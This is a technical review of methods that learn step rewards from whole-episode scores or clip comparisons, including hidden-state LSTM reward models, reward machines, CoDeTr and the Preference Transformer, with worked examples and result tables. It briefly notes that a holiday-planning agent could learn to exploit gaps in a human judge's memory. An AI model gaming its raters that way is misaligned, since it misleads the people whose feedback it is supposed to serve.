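Simulated judges, not people, scored all the bags. They applied one rule without error, even in the tests where scores weren't sums. Human raters might give different scores to two equally good clips. Because RBT's step rewards can depend on the rest of the bag, it could fit such errors using accidental differences between the clips, especially if it trained on only a few hundred scores. A test with human ratings would need to check both the agent's performance and the model's predictions on clips it hadn't trained on.

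## Scores that depend on what happened earlier: the hidden-state experiments

RBT can base a step's reward on the rest of its bag, including later steps, but the agent that trains on these rewards sees only the current state. In an earlier paper, Early and colleagues let a step's reward depend only on that step and earlier ones, and gave the agent a running record of the relevant history.

One task, called Key, shows why history can matter. An agent moves around a square room for 100 steps. One zone holds a key and another a treasure. Each step in the treasure zone earns 1 point if the agent has already visited the key zone, and nothing otherwise. The agent's state contains only its position, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key.

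An additive model with Markovian rewards can't express this rule. Suppose every visit to the key zone lasts one step, every visit to the treasure lasts ten, and the judge scores one episode of each kind:

| Episode | Judge's score | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither zone | 0 | 0 |
| Key only | 0 | 3.3 |
| Treasure only | 0 | 3.3 |
| Key, then treasure | 10 | 6.7 |

The fitted model gives 3.3 points for a step in the key zone and 0.33 for a step in the treasure zone. An agent trained on it would stay in the key zone for the whole episode and earn nothing from the judge. The model also gives "key, then treasure" and "treasure, then key" the same score because they contain the same steps, even though the second order earns 0.

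### A reward with a memory

Early and colleagues add a hidden state h, which carries information forward from one step to the next:

G = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + … + R(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁, h_T)

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here G is the score for a trajectory of T steps, R is the reward function, and δ is the rule that updates the hidden state h. In Key, h starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. Each step in the treasure zone earns h points.

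The score is still a sum, but the formula can represent many judges who don't add up the moments. For example, the uneven episode in the discussion of the peak-end rule had moments worth 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 3. If h records the highest moment so far and the latest one, the mean of those two values after each moment is 0, 0, 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If the reward for each moment is the change in this mean, the rewards are 0, 0, 5, −2.5, 0 and 1.5, which add up to the peak-end score of 4.

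The learner knows neither R nor δ. It searches for a reward function, an update rule and a starting value h₀ that together minimise

Σ ( judge's score − sum of predicted rewards )²

over all the scored trajectories. This is the least-squares objective of the additive methods, except that the model also has to work out what to remember.

The hidden state can represent a fact that the judge can see but the agent's state omits, such as whether the agent has the key. It can also represent something about the judge, such as a fading memory or a bad mood. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the consequences can differ. One of the paper's examples is a holiday-planning agent that learns from star ratings and concentrates on the moments that most affect them. If the hidden state represents gaps in the judge's memory, the agent can learn to exploit them.

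The formula also requires that the hidden state doesn't influence later events in the environment. A gymnastics judge's opinion meets this condition because it doesn't change the routine, but a chatbot user's annoyance may not, because it can change what the user writes next.

### Four models

The paper compares four neural networks, three of which include an LSTM, the type of network that RUDDER uses to retain information from earlier steps:

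- The independent model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. It has no memory and serves as the baseline.
- The final-prediction LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts its score from the last hidden state. Afterwards, the researchers apply the same prediction to each earlier hidden state and take the differences as step rewards.
- The step-reward LSTM computes a reward from the hidden state at every step, and training fits the sum of these rewards to the judge's score.
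- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but also passes the current step directly to the part of the network that computes the reward. The hidden state then needs to hold only what matters from the past.

Besides Key, the researchers used three tasks in the same room. In Timer, each step in the treasure zone scores −1 during the first half of the episode and +1 after that. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. In Charger, each step in a charging zone raises the value of later treasure steps by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, requires a simulated spacecraft to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

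The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted scores on trajectories that the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Final-prediction LSTM | 3.2 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Step-reward LSTM | 7.3 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

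On Key, a typical error was about 2.8 points for the independent model and 0.6 to 0.7 for the LSTMs. The first four columns average ten trained models. For Lunar Lander, the researchers divided the scores by 100. Because many of the LSTMs got stuck during training, they kept only the five models of each type whose predicted step rewards best matched the true ones, which nobody could do if the scores came from people.

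The final-prediction LSTM had the lowest error on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards were often useless. On Timer, their mean squared error was 101.8, while predicting 0 for every step would have given an error of at most 1. The network was trained only on its prediction at the end of each trajectory, so training never directly corrected its earlier predictions. RUDDER avoids this by training the prediction its network makes after every step.

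### Why the agent needs the memory too

To train an agent, Early and colleagues run the reward model alongside the environment. At each step, the model updates its hidden state and computes a reward. The agent receives this reward and observes both the hidden state and the environment's state. The reward is Markovian given these two states, so a standard algorithm can learn from it.

In Charger, the score depends on how long the agent charges before leaving. Of several routes the researchers wrote by hand, the best spends nearly half the episode charging and scores 44.2, while one that leaves too early scores 33.6 and one that leaves too late scores 30. Without the hidden state, an agent sees only its position and can't tell whether it has been charging for five steps or fifty, so it can't time its departure.

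In Key, an agent without the hidden state sees the same treasure zone give 1 point per step in some episodes and nothing in others. A learning algorithm that passes estimated values back from later steps will average the two, and so credit the direct route to the treasure as well as the detour through the key zone. Early and colleagues found that agents trained on the true rewards but without the hidden state did poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) allows for this by letting the policy depend on history, in a theoretical model where people grade whole episodes.

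Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents. On most tasks they came close to agents that received the true rewards and the true hidden state, and on Timer and Lunar Lander they did better.

### How a learned reward beat the true one

The improvement on Lunar Lander was largest for hovering, which earns 1 point for each step in a target zone. Agents trained with the skip-connection LSTM reached about 200 points for hovering, while those trained with the other two LSTMs almost never earned any. This difference would have been hard to predict from the average errors in the step rewards, because the step-reward LSTM's error was only about a quarter higher than the skip-connection LSTM's.

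Early and colleagues found three differences between the best skip-connection model and the true reward. The model gave more reward in the upper half of the hover zone, where a small drop is less likely to take the craft outside. It also gave slightly negative rewards near the edges of the screen, where an episode can end early, and intermediate rewards on the way up from the pad. These errors could help an agent learn, even though the researchers measured its success by the true reward.

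The scale of the hidden state may also have mattered. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a count that rises to 100 or 50, while most of the agent's other inputs are much smaller. An LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, which is usually easier for a neural network to use. In the other three tasks, where the learned model didn't beat the true reward, the true hidden state was already small. Rescaling the counts would show how much of the learned model's advantage came from scale.

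### Wrong scores and wrong memories

The researchers swapped the scores of some trajectories in the four room tasks to imitate unreliable judges. By nearly every measure, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the independent model did with correct scores.

Swapped scores are random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of trajectories, but people also make systematic errors. If a judge forgets about a key that the agent collected more than 50 steps ago, the model can fit the scores better by learning to ignore the key after 50 steps. More scores from the same judge would reinforce the error.

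The researchers also plotted the models' hidden state, which serves as memory, on a plane. They could do this because they had limited it to two numbers. In Key, the skip-connection LSTM placed the steps before and after collecting the key in separate regions. In Timer, it arranged the steps along a curve, with a sparse stretch around step 50, when the treasure changes value.

They then tested the Key model on hand-written trajectories and found that when the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there, the hidden state gradually drifted into the region that represented having the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned to treat time in the treasure zone as evidence of having the key, because the training data contained too few long stays without the key. They had made sure that half the trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but had set no quota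 for long stays without it.

### Learning a small automaton instead

An automaton is a more readable kind of memory. It has a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Key needs only two:

| Current memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Step in treasure zone | No key | 0 |
| No key | Step in key zone | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Step in treasure zone | Has key | 1 |

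Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, learn such automata from experience. In one example, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has ordered it and not yet received it. The agent records which histories led to a reward, and a standard algorithm finds an automaton that separates them from the rest. The agent then adds the automaton's state to its own.

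One of the algorithms they use, L*, needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a sequence of steps earns a reward, which the agent tests by trying to carry it out. The second is whether the current automaton is correct, which the agent checks by searching its records for a counterexample. If it finds none, it keeps exploring. Gaon and Brafman proved that this method eventually leads to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the reward rule, the agent keeps trying every action, and the underlying learning algorithm converges.

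*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) also uses L*, here to learn automata that output a number at each step. In its treasure hunt, the agent earns 10 points for finding a map, then 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for reaching the treasure and 180 for selling it. If the agent finds the map but then goes straight to the trader and on to the treasure, it earns nothing more. The agent must already know how its actions affect the environment and be able to recognise events such as finding the map.

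Real sensors sometimes miss events or report false ones. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) address this problem for reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards according to high-level events. Their method estimates the probability that each event occurred, then searches for a simple machine consistent with the more certain histories. The method performed about as well as methods with handcrafted machines and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network as memory. That agent did not use a hidden-state reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether automata would beat the LSTMs of Early and colleagues.

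*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents another method, which infers a reward machine from states and information about a policy, without named events or observed rewards. The paper demonstrates the method only in grid worlds.

Automata suit tasks with a few clear stages. Charger fits less well because the charge can take 51 values, and an exact automaton needs a state for each. A judge's mood may have no natural stages. Gaon and Brafman, and Rens and colleagues, also let the agent see when it earns a reward, while Early and colleagues train their models on only one total reward per trajectory. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) learns reward machines from comparisons between sequences, which is closer to human feedback.

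### What no Markovian reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found cases that no reward function based on the environment's states can capture.

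One of their examples has much the same structure as the one in which the robot had to leave the hall on the side opposite its starting room. A robot passes through two rooms and should switch on the light in exactly one. With Markovian rewards, the two acceptable policies earn the same on average as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

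Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. When they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting had some sets that no reward function could express.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. Adding memory to the state can therefore remove them. If the robot's state records what it did in the first room, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the second is enough.

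Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three broader kinds of task, and memory helps with them to different degrees:

- Avoiding risk. A designer may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate proved that, apart from shifting and rescaling, no new Markovian reward can transform the return while keeping the order of all trajectories, if the discount factor is at least 0.5. But if the state includes the points earned so far, each step can earn the change in a function that gives less weight to additional points.
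- Balancing several objectives. They proved that a single Markovian reward works only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a robot can serve one of two hospital wards per episode, and the designer wants the less-served ward to get as much service as possible on average. Alternating at random is best, but no score for single episodes can make it better than both fixed choices, because its average score lies between theirs. Remembering what happened earlier in an episode doesn't change this.
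- Preserving options. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, not only what it does. For any one environment, some Markovian reward gives the right ranking of policies, but generally no single reward works in every environment. A record of past steps doesn't solve this either, since it may not reveal which routes remain open.

These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward only has to make one policy optimal, a Markovian reward exists whenever that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer the stricter standard because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They also conclude that many reward-learning methods fit a type of model that can't represent the task.

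### From simulated judges to people

In every experiment by Early and colleagues, a program computed the scores from the true rule. The room tasks used 5,000 scored trajectories each, and Lunar Lander used 9,762. Few projects could get that many careful scores from people. The researchers acknowledge that people find it easier to compare two trajectories or call one good or bad than to give an exact total.

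The researchers also knew what the models had to learn. They used a hidden state of two numbers because they knew two would suffice, and they balanced the training data by outcomes such as collecting the key. They designed the Lunar Lander models to favour positive rewards because they knew the true rewards were never negative, and the trajectories for that task came from agents trained on the true reward. A designer who wants to model a judge's memory or mood would have none of this information.

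Later work has begun to test related methods with people. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network on labels marking whether a trajectory stayed within acceptable safety limits. Like the LSTMs, the network carries a summary of earlier steps forward. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. Factors of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1 give 0.45, and most of the drop comes from the third step. Later good behaviour can't raise the estimate, so the method suits a safety limit but not a judge who forgives a bad start. The main tests used computed labels on 12 simulated tasks, and a small additional study used human feedback.

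In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments of trajectories. They often gave different ratings to segments with similar total simulator reward. They may have cared about something the simulator's reward leaves out, been influenced by the order of events, or been inconsistent. A hidden-state model would be worth its extra complexity if reordering a segment's steps changed people's ratings more than asking them to rate the same segment again. The paper also cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-based methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the authors.

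## Scores dominated by a few moments: the Composite Delayed Reward Transformer

In the models of Early and colleagues, a step's reward depends only on that step and earlier ones. Such a model can match a judge who cares most about the high point of a clip, but only by rewarding a moment and then subtracting that reward if a later moment surpasses it. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang and colleagues propose the Composite Delayed Reward Transformer (CoDeTr), which weighs each moment after the whole segment has ended. They posted the paper in October 2024, and *Publications*, a list by Cai, one of the two lead authors, includes no journal or conference version.

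### A weighted sum

A composite delayed reward is a single score for a segment that may depend on the steps in any way. The agent receives the score at the end of the segment and 0 at every other step, and it tries to maximise its average total score per episode. The definition of bagged rewards already allowed such scores, but the Reward Bag Transformer (RBT) was tested mainly on scores that were sums over the steps.

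CoDeTr predicts the score of a segment B with n steps as

R̂(B) = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₙr̂ₙ

The reward r̂ₜ depends on the segment's steps up to t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. The weights always average one.

This formula can express the peak-end rule, part of the psychological evidence behind the paper. The uneven episode from earlier had moments worth 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 3, and a peak-end score of 4. If each reward is a sixth of the moment's worth, and the weights are 3 for the best and last moments and 0 for the others, the prediction is 3 × 5/6 + 3 × 3/6 = 4.

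### How attention sets the weights

Like RBT, CoDeTr starts with a causal transformer. From the transformer's summary of each step, the model computes the reward r̂ₜ, a query qₜ and a key kₜ. For each step i, an attention layer then divides one unit of attention among all n steps of the segment. The share that goes to step t is

aᵢₜ = exp(qᵢ · kₜ / √d) / [exp(qᵢ · k₁ / √d) + … + exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d)]

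where d is the length of the queries and keys. The weight of step t is the total attention it receives:

wₜ = a₁ₜ + a₂ₜ + … + aₙₜ

The weights for n steps add up to n, so the average weight is 1. If a three-step segment has shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for every i, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4. If the shares are all equal, every weight is 1 and the predicted score is the unweighted sum of the rewards. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores.

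RBT's formula is almost the same as CoDeTr's, although Tang and colleagues say that RBT assumes equal weights. RBT gives step i the reward aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …, where the a's are attention weights and the v's are learned values, and fits the sum of these rewards to the score. In that sum, each value is weighted by the total attention it receives, as in CoDeTr. The main difference is that CoDeTr confines attention to the scored segment, whereas RBT's attention covers everything in its input window. RBT also learns to predict the next state.

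### The three test scores

Tang and colleagues test the model on the same three rules as RBT. If r₁ to rₙ are the simulator's hidden step rewards, the scores are:

- **Sum Square:** |r₁| · r₁ + … + |rₙ| · rₙ
- **Square Sum:** |S| · S, where S = r₁ + … + rₙ
- **Max:** n · (e^(βr₁) · r₁ + … + e^(βrₙ) · rₙ) / (e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βrₙ))

In Max, β controls how strongly the highest rewards dominate. With β = 0, Max is the plain sum of the rewards. As β grows, Max approaches n times the highest reward.

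With β = 3, two segments with the same sum can get very different Max scores:

| Step rewards | Sum | Weights under Max | Max score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.14, 0.14, 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The difference can be much larger in long segments. A segment with one step worth 1 and 24 steps worth 0 scores 11.4. A segment with 25 steps worth 0.4 each scores 10, although its rewards add up to ten times as much.

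CoDeTr can reproduce Max exactly. If its rewards equal the true ones and qᵢ · kₜ / √d equals βrₜ for every i, its weights are those in the Max formula. Max is a favourable test because the simulated judge combines steps in the same way as the model. Matching Square Sum requires the model's other feature, rewards that depend on earlier steps. For example, three steps worth 1 each score 9, which CoDeTr can match with weights of 1 and rewards of 1, 3 and 5.

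### What an additive model gets wrong

An additive model can fit both segments in the table because it learns its own step rewards. It can give 2.73 to a step worth 1 and 0.33 to a step worth 1/3. But its predictions are too high when a segment contains several good steps. For three steps worth 1, it would predict 8.18, while their Max score is 3.

When the additive model is fitted to more kinds of segment, its predictions are a compromise between their scores. The next table shows the Max scores of three-step segments with zero to three good steps, worth 1 each. The remaining steps are neutral and worth 0. The additive model is a least-squares fit to these four scores. The last column assumes that the agent loses 0.5 points in energy for each good step.

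| Good steps | Judge's score | Additive fit | Judge's score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 1.70 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 2.62 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.54 | 1.50 |

The first good step adds 2.73 points to the judge's score, the second 0.20 and the third 0.07. The additive model assigns 0.92 to each, which is more than the 0.5 points deducted for taking one, so an agent trained on it takes three good steps and scores 1.50 points per segment. Taking only one would have scored 2.23. If the deduction were 1 point instead, the same agent would take no good steps and miss the valuable first one.

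The same error affects how an agent spreads its effort over an episode. Suppose it has enough energy for three good steps in three segments:

| Rule | All three in one segment | One in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 3 |
| Sum Square | 3 | 3 |
| Square Sum | 9 | 3 |
| Max (β = 3) | 3 | 8.18 |

An additive model with Markovian rewards gives both plans the same total, whatever values it has learned, so an agent trained on it can't learn to concentrate its effort under Square Sum or to spread it out under Max. Sum Square doesn't cause this problem, because it is a sum of separate step scores.

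Research on reward redistribution still commonly assumes that an episode's score is the sum of its step rewards. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) criticises earlier methods for treating step rewards as independent. Its method assumes that similar states and actions have similar rewards, so an error at one step also informs the estimates for related steps. This can make better use of a small number of scores. But the method still treats the score as approximately a sum, so it can't represent a good step that is worth less because another came before it.

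### Results on five tasks

Tang and colleagues tested CoDeTr on three MuJoCo robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and on two other simulated tasks, in which a fish has to hold itself upright and a cart has to swing up a pole. The agent received a score every 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps. Each setting had three runs of a million steps, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

SAC trained the policy on CoDeTr's rewards. The alternatives were SAC trained directly on the scores, HC, IRCR, RRD, RBT and LIRPG, which learns an additional reward to supplement rare ones. CoDeTr did better than these methods in most tasks under all three rules:

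- Under Sum Square, it continued to do well as segments got longer.
- Under Square Sum, its performance fell slightly with longer segments, but it kept a clear lead over most of the alternatives.
- Under Max, it still learned effectively, although a few steps accounted for most of each score.

The researchers report a significant drop for the methods they describe as assuming equally weighted sums (IRCR, RRD and RBT), and conclude that these methods depend heavily on that assumption. HC again worked only with short segments.

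As in the RBT experiments, the Sum Square results don't support the researchers' conclusion, because Sum Square is itself a sum. The wider spread of the scores may harm the additive methods there. Doubling every step reward quadruples the score under both Sum Square and Square Sum, so a fairer measure of the harm from assuming addition would be how much more these methods' performance drops under Square Sum than under Sum Square.

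The comparison with RBT is also hard to interpret. In the RBT paper, RBT beat the other methods in most tasks under the same three rules. Since the two models have nearly the same formula, CoDeTr's advantage may come from limiting attention to the scored segment. Testing RBT with only that change would show whether it does.

The tasks also involve little conflict between the rules. A robot that earns the highest possible reward at every step gets the highest possible score under every rule. The experiments therefore mainly test whether an agent can learn from scores that are hard to divide among steps. They are a weaker test of whether an additive model would lead it to pursue the wrong behaviour, as in the energy cost example.

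In a separate test where scores were ordinary sums over the steps, CoDeTr performed about as well as the best alternatives. The test used segments of 25, 100 and 500 steps, with six runs per setting. The extra flexibility therefore seems to do little harm when the judge adds up the steps, at least with this many scores. Even with 500-step segments, a million steps provide about 2,000 scores.

As in the RBT experiments, no people took part, and a program computed every score by a fixed rule. A human judge might instead give most weight to the best moment of one drive and the worst moment of another.

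### Do the weights show what mattered?

Tang and colleagues examined CoDeTr's weights and rewards on Ant, using 25-step segments. The weights stayed close to 1 when the scores were sums, but when the scores followed Max, they peaked at nearly the same steps as the simulator's true rewards. The predicted rewards were high while the robot moved stably and fell almost to zero when it failed.

This is a good sign, because nobody told the model which steps had dominated the score. But the training objective doesn't guarantee it. Weights and rewards affect the predicted score only through their product, so different combinations can fit equally well. For the segment with rewards 0, 0 and 1, both of these give the correct Max score:

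| | Weights | Rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended explanation | 0.14, 0.14, 2.73 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.73 |
| Alternative | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2.73 | 2.73 |

The alternative works for every other segment too. Since CoDeTr's rewards can depend on the past, each step's reward can be the change that step makes to the Max score of the segment so far. These changes add up to the final score without any weighting.

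The weights on Ant resembled the intended explanation, but only in a visual comparison of a few plots from one task. A stronger test would compare the learned weights with the exact ones from the Max formula, across several tasks and training runs. A human judge's scores don't come with exact weights, so researchers could instead edit out a moment the model weights heavily and check whether the judge's score changes as the model predicts.

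### What the agent receives

CoDeTr learns the weights with access to the whole segment, but it computes the agent's training rewards from only the current and earlier steps. For each step t, Tang and colleagues give the model the H steps ending at t and take the attention layer's output at t as the reward. This output is an average of the rewards r̂ in the window, weighted by the attention shares for step t.

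As a result, the agent can receive credit for a moment after it has passed. Suppose CoDeTr has learned Max perfectly in the intended way, segments have three steps, and H is also 3. A single good step at the end of the first segment then produces these rewards, if all earlier steps were worth 0:

| Step | Segment | True reward | Reward for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First | 0 | 0 |
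| 3 | First | 1 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Second | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | Second | 0 | 0.91 |
| 6 | Second | 0 | 0 |

The judge gives 2.73 to the first segment and 0 to the second, while the training rewards add up to 0.91 in the first and 1.82 in the second, so two thirds of the credit goes to steps that contributed nothing. The total over both segments is correct, but if the episode ended at step 3, the agent would lose the other 1.82 points.

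The scores also don't show how attention is divided within a segment. All the weights are 1 if every step attends only to itself, and also if every step attends equally to the whole segment. The first pattern rewards an action when it happens, while the second spreads its reward over several steps. The weights on Ant are close to 1, which is compatible with both patterns.

Theorem 1 in the RBT paper guarantees that the best policies stay the same only if the step rewards in each bag add up to its score. CoDeTr's training rewards don't generally meet that condition, even if it predicts every score perfectly. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) introduces ARES, which trains a transformer to predict an episode's return and uses the attention values to assign credit to individual steps. ARES explicitly doesn't require these step rewards to add up to the return.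 Such rewards may still help an agent learn, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

Another problem is that the policy, unlike the one in the hidden-state experiments, has no memory. In the example with the energy cost, the best plan is one good step per segment. To follow it, an agent must know whether it has already taken a good step in the current segment. If every step looks the same to the agent, the best it can do is take a good step at random about 63% of the time, which earns about 1.80 points per segment. This is better than the 1.50 points from the additive model, but well below the 2.23 an agent with memory could earn.

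### When the rule changes the behaviour

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same first author, gives clearer evidence that the choice of rule affects what an agent does. It keeps the step rewards fixed and changes only how the agent combines them. The agent knows these rewards, so it doesn't need a reward model.

Their method relies on the fact that many rules can process a sequence one reward at a time, starting from the end. For rewards of 2, 5 and 1, the maximum from each step onwards is 5, 5 and 1. Each maximum is the larger of the current reward and the next step's maximum. Computing an average requires two running numbers, the count and the sum, which are 3 and 8 at the first step. Standard algorithms estimate the sum of future rewards in this way, and the researchers replace that sum with these quantities.

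In a small grid world, each move carried a small penalty and reaching the goal earned a reward. An agent that maximised its highest reward, with later rewards discounted, ignored the penalties along the way and favoured short routes. An agent that maximised its lowest reward avoided the moves with the largest penalties.

The differences were larger in a version of Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the discounted sum landed smoothly and used little fuel. Those trained on the highest reward used their engines aggressively, flew erratically and were more likely to crash. Those trained on the lowest reward descended cautiously. Those trained on the sum minus the variance of the rewards stayed in the air until the episode ended, because both a successful landing and a crash produce an unusually large reward or penalty.

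These behaviours came from the same step rewards, so a designer who knew every step reward but chose the wrong rule for combining them could still train the wrong behaviour. The lander that maximised its highest reward also shows the risk of copying a judge's emphasis on peaks. If a judge's scores follow Max because of a memory bias, an accurate model of those scores could lead an agent to aim for brief impressive moments instead of a safe landing.

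The method is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent has two independent chances to earn 10 points, each with a probability of one half. Its highest reward is 10 in three cases out of four, so the average highest reward is 7.5. But each chance is worth 5 on average, so an algorithm that averages each reward before taking the maximum gets only 5 and undervalues the second chance. The researchers leave a full treatment of this problem for later work.

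## Comparisons between whole clips by human judges

In the experiments with RBT and CoDeTr, programs computed all the scores. Studies with human judges often ask people to watch two clips and pick the better one, which is easier than giving a score. This is still a judgement on bags, because the choice covers every step in both clips and doesn't show which step decided it.

### From choices to step rewards

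Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such choices to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Their reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

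where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the step rewards in the two clips. If the steps in clip 1 are worth 2, 1 and 0, and those in clip 2 are worth 0, 1 and 1, the sums are 3 and 2, and the person picks clip 1 with a probability of 73%.

Training adjusts the step rewards to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%.

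The formula has the same S-shaped curve as the one for thumbs up or down, but it depends on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. A judge giving a thumbs up or down almost always approves of both a 20-step episode worth 20 and one worth 19, but a judge comparing them picks the better one 73% of the time. Comparisons can therefore separate two excellent clips. However, if both clips have the same length, comparisons can't be used to determine the general level of the rewards, because adding a constant to every step reward leaves R₁ − R₂ unchanged.

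With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the simulator's true reward. Human comparisons were usually at least half as useful as those from a simulated judge, and on some tasks just as useful. On Ant they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour robots that stood upright. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They ran each task only once with human feedback.

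Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, roughly the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to the clip's length. With shorter clips, much of that time went into understanding what was being shown. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for comparing single states, which can be easier to judge and give richer information, but its method also accepts whole trajectories. The method replaces the sum of step rewards over a trajectory with the sum of the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities, so that people's choices train the policy directly.

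### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each clip's sum with

w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₙr̂ₙ

CoDeTr later used nearly the same formula for scores, with the same kind of history-dependent rewards and attention weights. The weights add up to 1 here and to n in CoDeTr. When all clips have the same length, this difference changes only the scale of the scores.

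The researchers acted as the judges, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons of three-second clips for each of 12 datasets of recorded robot behaviour. Agents then learned from the recordings, using the rewards each model assigned. The table also shows results with a simulated judge, which always chose the clip with the higher sum of the benchmark's own rewards. The LSTM is the skip-connection model from the hidden-state experiments, adapted to comparisons. Scores for the robot arm are success rates in per cent. For the other tasks, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Each figure is an average over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset.

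| Task | Judge | Additive model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Simulated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | Simulated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking robots | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

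With human judges, the Preference Transformer had the best average on all three kinds of task. In the maze, it beat the additive model by 29 points with human judges and by 24 points with a simulated judge that added up the steps perfectly, so most of its lead there must come from something other than people's failure to add. Kim and colleagues suggest that information about earlier steps helps the model produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

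On the hopping and walking robots, the Preference Transformer's lead over the additive model grew from half a point with the simulated judge to 21 points with people. The larger lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from one Hopper dataset, on which the additive model averaged only 11.6 and its results varied widely between runs. On the other three datasets, the additive model averaged 79.4 and the Preference Transformer averaged 83.5.

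The table is more conclusive about simulated judges. For the hopping and walking robots, testing only on simulated comparisons would have led to choosing the LSTM, which did 13 points worse than the Preference Transformer when people judged the clips.

People and the simulated judge often disagreed about the same pair of clips. In one pair, the simulated judge preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back. An additive model could learn to penalise this, so the disagreement is about what matters in a clip, not how its moments combine. The maze instructions also required judges to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal. An additive model can only approximate such a strict priority.

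Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot a double backflip. This is a clearer case for using history, because the reward model has to track how many times the robot has turned. A robot trained with a Markovian reward model failed to learn the trick.

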